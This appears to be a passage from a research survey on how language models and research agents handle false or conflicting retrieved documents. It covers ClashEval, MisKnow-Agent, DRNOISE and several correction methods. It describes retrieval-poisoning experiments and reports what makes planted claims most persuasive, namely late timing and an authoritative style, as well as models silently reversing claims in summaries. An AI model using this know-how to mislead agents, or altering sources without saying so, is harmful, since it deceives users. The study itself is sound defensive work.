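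The test used 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one makes a claim the model should agree with and the other makes a conflicting claim. Each document presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised about 99% of the agreeable documents faithfully, but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models tended to do worse. The gap between the two kinds of document was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B.

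Some of these failures were invisible to the reader. When summarizing documents with unsafe or socially sensitive claims, one version of the open model Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without saying so in 46.9% of its summaries. The rate was 6.2% before a training stage in which the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did this (1.3%) and more often refused to write the summary.

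Kochelka and colleagues found only a slight loss of faithfulness when models turned false records into sentences, probably because the records contained local Czech and Slovak facts that models only partly know. This is consistent with the results of Zahraei and colleagues, who also found almost no gap on subjects where a model had no confident belief. Models seem to alter a source mainly when they are sure it is wrong or when the claim concerns safety.

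A model can also fail both standards. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 often followed plausible passages even when told to ignore them. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on ones consistent with its own knowledge. Making the model more faithful to passages would fix only the second fault and would probably make the first worse.

A benchmark's scoring therefore has to match its prompt. FutureBench counts the real-world answer as correct under every prompt, including Passage-first, which tells the model to prefer the passage if it conflicts with its own knowledge. The 97% adoption rates under that prompt mostly reflect obedience to the instruction. They are a good reason not to write such a prompt, but weak evidence that the models have bad judgement. Epi-Scale has a milder version of this problem, and acknowledges that its standard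 prompt encourages reliance on the passage. ClashEval's standard prompt is ambiguous, because "use" could mean "consult" or "obey", but a model that gives the planted answer under its strict prompt is following instructions.

### Reporting the claim and flagging the error

A model can sometimes report both the document's answer and its own. For example, it could write that the document gives a maximum dose of 45 mg, but that the usual maximum is 30 mg and the reader should check. This serves both readers who want to know what the document contains and those who want to know the dose. Unlike in flagged adoption, the model doesn't endorse the planted answer.

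Zahraei and colleagues accept this solution for summaries, as long as the disclaimer is explicit and separate. They count it as a failure if the model puts its doubts in the summary itself, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "alleges" or adding the word "debunked", because a reader could mistake the model's opinion for the document's wording.

Many tests don't allow such an answer. FutureBench's prompts allow only the final answer, and a multiple-choice test may record only a letter. Allowing a longer response doesn't guarantee a warning. Lai and Huang took 31 questions about newer events, all ones where o4-mini had dropped a right answer under Verify, and asked the model to say what it knew and whether the passage agreed with that. It still adopted the false answer in 27 cases. In its responses, it mentioned neither its earlier answer nor a conflict, and in some of the longer ones it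 argued for the false claim.

Asking a model to warn about conflicts can also make it less accurate on ordinary, consistent documents. When Ming and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information, its accuracy on these documents fell from 90% to 85%.

A warning can also mislead when the model's own knowledge is wrong. In ClashEval's olanzapine example, the model's own answer was 20 mg, so flagging the true passage would have cast doubt on the correct dose of 30 mg. The reader would at least have seen both figures, but when a model silently replaces the document's figure with its own, the reader sees only the model's.

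## Several passages and research agents

A search system usually returns several passages, so a model usually reads a planted error alongside other text. Wu and colleagues ran a small test of this situation by giving GPT-4o and Claude Opus five documents per ClashEval question instead of one. The five were the usual passage, either true or altered, and four others chosen by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors of two texts point in the same direction.

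The first three result columns cover trials where the prior answer was right and the passage was wrong, and the last column covers the reverse.

| Model and number of documents | Adopted the wrong passage | Kept the right prior answer | Neither | Followed the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one | 58.2% | 35.5% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o, five | 38.3% | 53.5% | 8.2% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus, one | 28.7% | 60.8% | 10.5% | 90.1% |
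| Claude Opus, five | 23.7% | 61.8% | 14.5% | 77.8% |

GPT-4o adopted errors far less often with five documents than with one, and its rate of correct answers rose by nearly as much. Claude Opus's adoption rate fell by only five points, while its rate of answers that matched neither source rose by four. Its confidence intervals for one and five documents also overlap.

Over all the questions, the extra documents lowered accuracy with the correct passage from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus. Wu and colleagues conclude that more documents lower overall accuracy, but the result depends on the measure. On ClashEval's equally weighted accuracy measure, the table implies a rise from about 63% to 70% for GPT-4o and a fall from about 75% to 70% for Claude Opus.

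It is unclear why GPT-4o improved, because the paper doesn't name the collection that the four extra documents came from or report whether any of them contained the right answer. Wu and colleagues also list no fields for these documents in the public dataset. Some of them could easily have contained the right answer, since several news stories from the same ten days may repeat a figure. GPT-4o might have copied the answer from one of them instead of relying on what it knew.

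Claude Opus's results are weak evidence against that explanation. If the extra documents had often contained the right answer, Claude Opus should also have given noticeably more right answers, but it gained only one point. The extra text may instead have made the main passage less influential, which would also explain why both models followed correct passages less often.

### When some of a hundred passages are wrong

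Researchers had studied larger collections of passages before ClashEval. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) gave question-answering models up to 100 Wikipedia passages at once. (They are not the group behind RGB.) Their main model, Fusion-in-Decoder, processes each passage separately with the question, then uses all the results together as it writes the answer.

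They first took questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. On Natural Questions, the model then gave the original answer only 2.4% of the time, compared with 17% in the experiment they were revisiting, in which Longpre and colleagues used a single passage.

Training seems to explain the difference better than the number of passages in the test. When tested with one passage, a model trained with 50 passages per question gave the original answer 0.3% of the time, while a model trained with one passage did so 10.1% of the time. The 50 passages contained the answer for about 87% of questions, so copying usually worked during training. A single passage contained it less than half the time, so training rewarded memorizing answers more.

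Chen and colleagues then altered only some of the passages. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages for a Natural Questions item mentioned the answer. When they altered a random half of these, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. They concluded that the model used its stored knowledge to break ties. That is probably part of the explanation, but the substitutes were random names and dates, and the model favored the original answer less when the alternative was more realistic, such as an answer from an outdated version of Wikipedia.

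The passages also had unequal influence. Altering a random quarter of the relevant passages changed about 8% of the answers, but altering the top-ranked quarter changed about 30%. In another test, the researchers altered all the relevant passages except the three that the model attended to most. The model still gave the original answer 69% of the time, although the altered passages outnumbered the unaltered ones by more than four to one on average. Adding true passages to a prompt may therefore help little if the false one is the best match for the question.

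The model's confidence was a poor indicator of these conflicts. On Natural Questions, its confidence in the right answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the relevant passages were altered and in 52% when all of them were, both close to chance. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate program to decide when the model should abstain. After training on swapped names, this program scored 98.6% on conflicts of the same kind but only 13.6% on conflicts caused by ambiguous questions.

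### How a false claim gets into a research report

These models receive all their passages at once, while a research agent chooses what to search for, reads some of the results, and decides what to do next. Zhu and colleagues describe this process as a changing research state that contains the plan, the evidence so far and any notes. At each step the agent plans, searches, reads, analyzes or synthesizes, and adds the result to the state. It writes the final report from whatever is in the state at the end.

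A false claim usually reaches a research agent through a search. The preview in the search results can already contain the claim, so the agent may adopt it without opening the page. If the agent does open the page, it may condense the text into notes. If those notes include the claim but not its doubtful source, the agent would have little reason to question the claim later.

A retrieved claim can then affect the agent's plan. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a compound's identification number in the PubChem chemical database. It found the number 325.8 on a page and correctly recognized it as a molecular weight. But it then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of the wrong compound. A scorer that looked only for "325.8" in the answer would miss the page's influence.

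An early error can also resurface when an agent writes its report. The research system WebThinker divides a task into narrow searches, compresses what it finds into a memory, and drafts the report section by section. In some WebThinker runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, the agent had found misleading evidence early and retrieved it from memory while drafting.

### MisKnow-Agent: false conclusions in finished reports

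Zhu and colleagues built MisKnow-Agent to measure how often such errors survive into the final report. They took 100 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a test of long research reports, and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write a false conclusion and supporting documents for each. They checked every false conclusion by hand against authoritative sources. Five models with web search also had to agree that each document was misleading. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers added them only to private search pools and published nothing on the web.

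In one task, the question is how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion is that a setting in a new release of a chemistry program solves the problem, and it comes with invented figures for the improvement in accuracy.

The researchers tested two open-source systems, WebThinker and DeerFlow, each with three language models. They used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to judge whether each report endorsed the false conclusion, and its judgments matched those of human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports.

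Without misleading documents, none of the reports adopted the false conclusion. With one misleading document, the adoption rate averaged 54.7% across the six combinations. More documents made little difference. The average peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five.

The 0% result confirms that the documents caused the adoptions, but it doesn't show that the agents knew the conclusions were false. An agent that hadn't read the documents would be unlikely to reach conclusions this specific, such as that a nonexistent setting improves accuracy by a particular amount.

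### Rank, timing and source

The position of misleading documents in the search results hardly affected how often models adopted them. Average adoption was 66.2% when the documents were at the top of the list, 65.5% in their natural positions, and 64.5% at the bottom. The lists had ten results by default, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a page that ranked fiftieth.

Timing mattered far more. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents appeared in the first search and 85.5% when they appeared in the last one before the final report. WebThinker adopted the false claim much less often than DeerFlow when the documents came early (27.7% against 53.3%), but slightly more often when they came late (87.7% against 83.3%). Its advantage with early documents probably came from the later searches, which could turn up evidence that contradicted or displaced the false claim.

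In a third condition, the documents were available during the middle of the research, and adoption was 44.2%. That figure is harder to compare with the others because the documents appeared only if they matched one of the agent's searches. In the first and last searches, the researchers inserted them directly.

Agents also adopted claims more often when the source looked authoritative. Their reports endorsed the claim in 61.0% of cases when the document came from a high-authority institution, 57.7% for medium authority and still 46.2% for low authority. The rate was 61.0% for documents in the style of a research paper and 37.5% for social media posts. Giving more weight to a research institute than to a forum is generally sensible, but the agents apparently judged authority from the document itself.

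Google's Gemini Deep Research reacted more strongly to authority, adopting the false conclusion 54% of the time with high-authority documents and 8% with low-authority ones. It also adopted the conclusion more often with three documents (54%) than with one (27%). The researchers couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. An agent might reasonably trust files from its user more than pages from the web, so these results are only loosely comparable with those of the other systems.

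### Finding the document and believing it

An agent can avoid a false conclusion by rejecting the document or simply by never finding it. Zhu and colleagues separate the two possibilities:

adoption rate = reach × adoption after exposure.

Reach is the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved at least one misleading document. The second factor is the share of those tasks in which the report endorsed the false conclusion. The equation is exact here because no report endorsed the false conclusion unless the agent had retrieved a document that supported it.

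| Model | System | Reach | Adoption after exposure | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72.0% | 76.4% | 55.0% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94.0% | 80.9% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97.0% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92.0% | 65.2% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96.0% | 67.7% | 65.0% |

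With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker's adoption rate was 21 points lower than DeerFlow's, mostly because it found the misleading documents less often. When it did find one, it adopted the claim nearly as often as DeerFlow did. With Qwen, both systems found the documents almost every time, but WebThinker adopted their claims less often. The difference in adoption rate was statistically significant only with Intern-S1-Pro.

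All three of these models were among the five that had checked the documents, and the researchers kept only documents that all five classified as misleading when that was the only question. The check therefore doesn't measure how often the models detect misleading documents, but it shows that a model can identify a document as false in a focused check and still endorse its conclusion during a longer task.

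Zhu and colleagues tested two ways to add that checking to the research process. One was an instruction to verify important claims before relying on them, and the other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. On DeerFlow, adoption without a defense was 60% to 76%, depending on the model. The instruction reduced it to 37% to 57%, the second agent to 20% to 58%, and both together to 15% to 62%. Using both worked better than using either alone for DeepSeek and Qwen, but slightly worse for Intern-S1-Pro. The second agent searched the same pool as the first, so it could find the misleading documents again and take them as confirmation.

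### DRNOISE: a direct answer among indirect records

MisKnow-Agent's tasks are open-ended, which makes it hard to know what evidence an agent could have found against the false conclusion. *DRNOISE* controls the available evidence more tightly. Each of its 100 tasks has one right answer, which the agent can work out from either of two sets of records, though no single record states it. The researchers run each task twice in the same searchable collection, adding one ordinary-looking document with a false answer the second time.

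One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent can work out that the answer is Brindle Components by combining certificate dates, shipping schedules and arrival times. The added document, a short trade-publication review, names Orison Fabrication instead.

The main measure, conditional deference, is the share of tasks solved without the false document that the agent answers with the planted value once the document is present. The results are averages over three runs:

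| Model | Right without false document | Right with false document | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four stronger models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7.3, but it had little accuracy to lose.

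The false document seems to have made agents stop searching too early. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the document and 4.5 with it. The share of runs in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. Every run with the false document also retrieved at least one truthful record, so the agent usually had some relevant evidence but didn't follow it up.

A simple case in the paper shows how quickly early stopping can add up. Suppose an agent needs m further steps to refute a false claim, has a chance s of stopping before each step, and gives the false answer whenever it stops early. The chance that it gives the false answer is

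1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 20% and m is 5, that is about 67%, even if the agent always answers correctly once it has all the evidence. Allowing it more searches wouldn't help, because it stops before reaching the limit. The researchers didn't estimate s or m for any real agent, so this example only illustrates how the failure could arise.

Other tests support the view that search was the main difficulty. When GPT-5.4 received all the records directly, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it. In the ordinary search test, it had answered only 12 correctly with the false document present. (This figure comes from a single run, so it differs from the average in the table.) But some failures had another cause. In two of the runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved evidence refuting it.

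The agents also strongly preferred documents that stated an answer outright. Replacing one set of records with a report that gave the right answer directly raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 63 and reduced its conditional deference from 84.0% to 35.8%. Many real web pages state true answers directly, so the imbalance in the main test is probably more severe than in most real searches.

The type of source made a difference only when the source had little credibility. Conditional deference was 84.0% for the trade review and 82.7% for an official audit report, but 54.3% for a hedged, anonymous forum post.

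A general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28. Two specific instructions raised it to 67 and 64, but they told the agent to trust detailed records over summaries, which effectively describes the trap. Checking helped more here than in FutureBench, probably because the agent could look for other evidence instead of having only one passage to judge.

### True documents that answer another question

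An accurate document can mislead an agent. In one example from *Lazy Grounding*, an agent asked for the official Best Picture winner finds a true statement about the film initially announced as the winner, and answers with that film. To test for this mistake, Zhang and colleagues changed a detail in a question so that it had a different answer. They added true documents about the changed question to the search results, then asked the original question.

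The researchers used 100 questions from each of four existing benchmarks and ran each question three times with and without the added documents. With the documents added, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across three models and the four benchmarks. The largest fall was for Tongyi DeepResearch on xbench, from 69.3% to 52.0%.

The agents gave the answer to the changed question in about 19% of runs on average, a much larger share than the fall in accuracy. Many of these runs were on questions that the agent would have got wrong anyway. On xbench, Tongyi gave the answer to the changed question in 20.7% of the cases it had got right without the added documents, and in 41.3% of the cases it had got wrong.

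Gemini 3 Flash was much less affected on xbench, where its accuracy fell by 3.3 points. In 100 sampled runs per model, the added documents appeared in the search results every time, but Tongyi opened at least one in 74 runs and Gemini in only two. On another benchmark, BrowseComp+, the documents seem to have helped Gemini, whose accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%. In one case, it used the neighboring answer as a clue to find the right one. Removing every such document would therefore discard useful evidence.

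As in MisKnow-Agent, late evidence had more influence than early evidence. Tongyi gave the neighboring answer in 9% of runs when the document appeared early and 15% when it appeared late. Instructing GPT-5 mini to state exactly what each piece of evidence supports reduced such answers on xbench from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so other errors must have replaced most of the avoided answers.

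### No prior answer to override

GPT-5.4's 80.4% in DRNOISE and GPT-4o's 60.8% in ClashEval measure different failures, so comparing them doesn't show that newer models have become more gullible. In ClashEval, the model has already given the right answer from memory. In DRNOISE, a model couldn't have learned from its training whether Brindle Components delivered its shipments on time. An agent that names Orison Fabrication has therefore accepted a claim without enough checking, but it hasn't given up anything it knew.

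The tests also take their percentages over different sets of responses:

| Test | What the model can use against the misleading answer | Responses in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| ClashEval | Its own right answer | Trials with a right prior answer and a wrong passage |
| MisKnow-Agent | Other pages, and any background knowledge | All valid completed reports |
| DRNOISE | Records that it must find and combine | Tasks solved without the false document |
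| *Lazy Grounding* | Other pages, and any background knowledge | All runs |

DRNOISE is restricted to solved tasks, much as ClashEval is restricted to right prior answers, but solving a task with a search tool doesn't show that the agent could answer without searching. MisKnow-Agent has no such restriction, and some of its false conclusions concern things that don't exist. A model might have no prior belief about a nonexistent software setting, for example.

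The closest single-passage comparison is probably with FutureBench's newer events, where models also answered few questions correctly without the false passage and baseline adoption was 72% to 94%. The comparison is rough because every FutureBench prompt contained the false passage, while an agent may never find it, or may find it along with evidence against it.

To find out whether searching makes a model more or less likely to abandon what it knows, researchers would first need to ask it questions closed-book and keep only those it answers correctly. They could then plant the same error once in a single passage and once in a collection that the model has to search.

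## Correction methods and the share of passages that are wrong

Methods for making a model resist planted errors include rewording the prompt, comparing the model's token probabilities, changing how it picks words, retraining it, and having a separate program choose between two answers. Most of these methods also make the model reject more true passages, so whether a method helps depends on how often the passages are wrong.

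### Comparing two confidence scores

After finding that models follow passages less often when they are confident in their prior answers, Wu and colleagues built a simple correction on the pattern. It takes two runs per question:

1. Ask the question without a passage, and record the answer and the mean probability of its tokens.
2. Ask it again with the passage, and record the same two things.
3. If the first probability is higher, return the first answer. Otherwise, return the second.

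Suppose a model gives an Olympic record as 49.45 seconds with a mean probability of 0.80. It then reads an altered passage and answers 1:13.567 with a mean probability of 0.94. The correction returns the false time because its mean probability is higher.

Comparing the probabilities directly favors answers given with a passage, because their probabilities apparently clustered near 1, while those of prior answers were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The second version of the correction therefore compares percentiles. If 0.80 is higher than 80% of the model's probabilities without a passage, and 0.94 is higher than only 40% of its probabilities with one, the method returns the prior answer, 49.45.

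| Model | Correction | Accuracy | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | Probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | Percentile | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9% | 31.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Probability | 59.6% | 25.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Percentile | 70.1% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3 | None | 50.0% | 26.4% | 2.1% |
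| Llama-3 | Probability | 55.6% | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3 | Percentile | 64.9% | 11.1% | 18.8% |

The biases listed in ClashEval's corrected results, like those in its uncorrected results, are half of the underlying rates, which are given here. With the percentile correction, GPT-4o still adopted about 21% of the wrong passages that contradicted a right prior answer, down from 61%. It also kept about 17% of its wrong prior answers when the passage was right, up from 4%. For Llama-3, the share of wrong prior answers kept rose to about 38%.

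Any method that returns the prior answer more often will adopt fewer errors, even if it chooses when to do so at random. Wu and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing final answers with prior answers until prior bias reached 8.5%, which gave an accuracy of 57.5%. GPT-4o's published rates imply an accuracy closer to 60%. Both figures are far below the 75.4% achieved using probabilities, so the probabilities help identify which answers to replace.

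### When memory is worth trusting

ClashEval's accuracy measure weights right and wrong passages equally, but a real search system's conflicts may split very differently. Let π be the share of conflicts in which the passage is right, and assume that exactly one of the two sources is right in each conflict. Without correction, GPT-4o answered correctly in 32.7% of the conflicts where only its prior answer was right and in 90.3% of those where only the passage was right. Its expected accuracy is therefore

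0.327(1 − π) + 0.903π = 0.327 + 0.576π.

A system that always answers from memory scores 1 − π, and one that follows every passage perfectly scores π. GPT-4o scores 0.327 + 0.576π, so it beats the memory-only system when π is above about 0.43 and the passage-following system when π is below about 0.77.

With the percentile correction, GPT-4o's accuracy depends much less on π, the share of conflicts in which only the passage is right. The published accuracy and biases imply that the corrected model answered correctly in about 73% of conflicts when only its memory was right and about 78% when only the passage was, so its overall accuracy on these conflicts is roughly 0.73 + 0.05π.

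| Method | π = 0.2 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, no correction | 44% | 62% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, percentile correction | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Perfect passage-following | 20% | 50% | 90% |

Of these four, memory alone is best when π is below about 0.26, the percentile correction is best from there to about 0.77, and passage-following is best above that. The percentile correction ranks each set of scores against itself, which removes the passage's overall advantage in confidence, so it tends to pick the two sources about equally often. This suits ClashEval's weighting, but it would work poorly for a system whose passages are nearly always right.

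A system's π can be quite different from its share of true passages because it also depends on what the model knows. GPT-4o knew 46.7% of ClashEval's answers. Suppose 5% of passages are wrong, and errors are equally common on facts the model knows and facts it doesn't. Then only the passage would be right on 0.95 × 0.533, or 50.6%, of the questions, and only the model's memory on 0.05 × 0.467, or 2.3%. π would be about 0.96, and the percentile correction would do more harm than good. About a quarter of the passages would have to be wrong for the correction to help overall. For a model that knew 90% of the answers and otherwise behaved like GPT-4o, that threshold would be about 3%. Corrections could therefore become more useful as models learn more, even if search results get no worse.

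There is little evidence on π in real systems. Pham and Tran cite *Astute RAG* (2025), which studied passages from a commercial search engine and found that the model was right 47.4% of the time when the passages conflicted with its knowledge. If exactly one source was right in each conflict, π was about 0.53, well inside the range where the percentile correction does best. But *Astute RAG* used different questions and a different model.

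The calculation leaves out conflicts in which both sources are wrong, where choosing between them can't help. It also assumes that GPT-4o's two success rates don't change with π. If a system's errors were subtler than ClashEval's, GPT-4o would probably adopt more of them, and its line would start lower.

### Fixed rules and the best possible score

In October 2026, Pham and Tran turned this kind of comparison into a general argument. They score a right answer as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and an abstention as 0, so answering pays only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. They also define π more broadly, as the share of right answers among all the answers that passages give, including those the model agrees with. If a method ignores π, its expected score is

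S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0),

where S(1) is its score when every passage is right and S(0) is its score when every passage is wrong. The graph of this formula is a straight line.

Someone who knew π could switch to whichever method was best at that value. Among the four methods in the table, they would use memory first, then the percentile correction, then passage-following as π increased. The graph of the best available score falls, runs nearly flat, and then rises. If every possible method were available, the graph would be a convex curve, which bends upwards. The score of a fixed rule is a straight line that touches this curve where the rule is optimal and lies below it everywhere else.

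The proof doesn't give the size of the gap, so a rule with a high, flat line might be close to the optimum for most systems. The proof also assumes that systems differ only in their share of right passages, and that a method behaves the same way on right passages in every system, and likewise on wrong ones. Pham and Tran's own tests include a case where this assumption fails.

### Amplifying the passage

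Some methods adjust the model's token probabilities while it writes. Context-aware decoding (CAD), published in 2024, compares the probabilities with and without the passage and favours the tokens that the passage made more likely. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, write CAD and several related methods as versions of one formula:

q(y) ∝ p_passage(y)^τ · p_memory(y)^(1 − τ).

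Here y is a possible next token, and q(y) is its adjusted probability. If τ is 0, the model ignores the passage, and if τ is 1, it decodes as usual. Values between 0 and 1 mix the model's probabilities with and without the passage. Above 1, the exponent on the probability without the passage is negative, so the method penalises tokens that were likely without it.

Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 95% and Lyon 5% as the capital of France, and a false passage changes these to 30% and 70%. CAD at its usual setting, τ = 2, strengthens the error by raising Lyon to about 99%. The same effect is useful when the passage corrects an outdated memory, which is the case CAD was designed for.

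A later method, AdaCAD, sets the strength of the push separately at each token. It uses τ = 1 + JSD, where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions p and q differ:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2.

KL(p‖m) is the sum of p · ln(p/m) over the possible tokens. In the Paris example, the divergence is 0.26, so τ is 1.26 and Lyon gets about 86%.

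If the two distributions are exchanged, the model starts out favouring Lyon at 70% and a true passage raises Paris to 95%. The divergence is still 0.26, because the formula is symmetric in p and q. Since it doesn't identify which source caused the conflict, AdaCAD applies the same push towards the passage in both cases, although the passage is wrong in the first and right in the second.

Pham and Tran express this with Bayes' rule. The odds that the passage is right rather than the model equal the odds before seeing any evidence, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the passage is right than if the model is. If a signal has the same distribution in both cases, that multiplier is 1 and the signal can't change the odds. Pham and Tran had to test whether the divergence has the same distribution in both cases, because its symmetric formula doesn't guarantee that. For example,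 the divergence could be larger on average when the model's memory is right, because the model tends to be more confident then.

### GRACE

The GRACE benchmark keeps each question fixed and changes only the evidence. Its questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions that can be answered from Wikidata, and the model receives a small set of Wikidata facts as context. Each question has four versions of the context: one contains the correct facts, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces the correct answer with a false one, and one contains both the correct and the false answer. For example, one false context gives Vladimir Lenin as the author of *The Double Helix*, James Watson's memoir about DNA.

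On 300 questions where Llama-3.1-8B's output began with a name, AdaCAD's divergence was higher with the false context than with the correct one 68% of the time. With the false context, however, the divergence averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, a difference well within the margin of error. For a Qwen model, the average was 0.169 in both cases.

There were 267 questions that Llama answered correctly without any context. With a false context, the results were:

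| Method | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCAD | 69.7% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| CAD | 47.9% | 11.2% | 40.8% |
| Plain reader | 19.9% | 12.0% | 68.2% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 16.5% | 32.2% | 51.3% |

The plain reader is the same model with one prompt and no correction. CAD and AdaCAD gave far more wrong answers than the plain reader, mostly where it had abstained, and hardly changed the number of right ones. With correct contexts, AdaCAD had the best score of any method tested on Llama, 66.8 against 55.7 for the plain reader. (These scores are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.)

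The prompts probably explain part of the gap between 69.7% and 19.9%. The plain reader's prompt included a warning that neither source was automatically authoritative and a fixed reply for insufficient evidence, while CAD and AdaCAD used AdaCAD's prompts. Testing ordinary decoding with AdaCAD's prompts would isolate the effect of the amplification. The plain reader was also cautious only with Llama. With Qwen, it gave wrong answers to 72.4% of the questions the model knew.

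### A system with an adjustable prior

In Pham and Tran's system, the model first writes the notes described earlier six times, recording what it knows about the question and the retrieved facts. A small neural network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reports the context's answer and its own answer separately, and a classifier called the selector estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right.

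The user supplies an estimate of π, and the system adjusts every candidate that came from the context:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit 0.25,

where logit p is ln[p/(1 − p)], and 0.25 is the share of fully correct contexts in the selector's main training data. If the selector gives the context's answer a probability of 40%, setting π to 0.9 raises it to about 95%, while setting π to 0.1 lowers it to about 18%. The system returns the most probable candidate if its probability is above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

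On GRACE, with an equal number of questions in each version, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. Pham and Tran also mixed correct and false contexts in different proportions and told the system the true proportion. The system scored highest in every mixture, by up to 26 points with Qwen and 12 with Llama, but its lead was close to zero when almost all the contexts were correct.

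Most of the overall gain came from the notes. Removing them lowered the overall score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, whereas changing π between 0.1 and 0.5 moved it by about two points at most. The choice of π matters far more when most contexts are wrong. Qwen's score on false contexts was 17.9 at π = 0.25 and −63.7 at π = 0.99. These results probably overstate how well the system works, because Pham and Tran developed it on GRACE and trained the selector on similar questions.

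### The preregistered ClashEval run

For an outside test, Pham and Tran froze the system and recorded their hypotheses and scoring rules in a file with a digital fingerprint, which would expose later changes. They then ran the system once on 10,942 ClashEval records, 89% of which had altered passages. They switched to a newer selector after registering the test but before reading any output, and reported results for both versions. The newer selector did better, and the table shows its results at the registered setting of π = 0.25. Scores are again right answers minus wrong answers.

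| Method | Llama, all | Llama, original | Llama, altered | Qwen, all | Qwen, original | Qwen, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Tran's system | −29.1 | 44.8 | −38.6 | −22.5 | 83.2 | −36.1 |
| Plain reader | −40.2 | 75.3 | −55.0 | −53.9 | 84.6 | −71.7 |
| ClashEval's probability correction | −55.9 | 76.6 | −72.9 | −47.7 | 87.8 | −65.1 |
| AdaCAD | −50.4 | 78.9 | −67.0 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
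| Astute RAG | −32.8 | 48.9 | −43.3 | −22.2 | 57.8 | −32.5 |
| GenRead | −9.5 | −9.1 | −9.5 | −35.9 | −38.5 | −35.5 |

As predicted, the system beat the plain reader with both models. The prediction that it would at least match the best existing method failed with Llama, where GenRead scored almost 20 points higher. GenRead has the model write its own passage and ignores the retrieved one. It abstained on 62% of the questions, which helps when 89% of passages are wrong. With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG, which also uses passages the model writes. Astute RAG lost much more accuracy on the original passages, so it would fall behind the system if a quarter of the passages were right.

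Llama's improvement over the plain reader came from answering less often. On altered passages, the system answered 51% of the questions and got 88% of those wrong, while the plain reader answered 80% and got 84% of those wrong. Qwen's improvement was more useful because the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 89% to 73%.

With Llama, the selector was badly calibrated on ClashEval. It gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. Pham and Tran had trained it on lists of facts, while ClashEval has prose passages with graded errors, so the training and test data differed in more than π. Giving the system the true share of right passages reduced its average calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31.

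A formatting fault also lowered Llama's score on the original passages. Llama often wrote answers like "Piqray | 300 MG", but the program passed only the part before the bar to the selector, so the selector received the drug's name as a candidate without its dose. The registered scoring program had the same fault and would have given the plain reader −70.2 instead of −40.2. Pham and Tran used the corrected score in their main comparison, although it made their own advantage much smaller.

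The poor result for ClashEval's correction isn't a failed replication, because the name in the table matches the simpler version of the correction, not the percentile version, and this run included thousands of trials in which both sources were wrong. The comparison also doesn't isolate the correction's effect, because the correction used different prompts from the plain reader and had no rule for abstaining.

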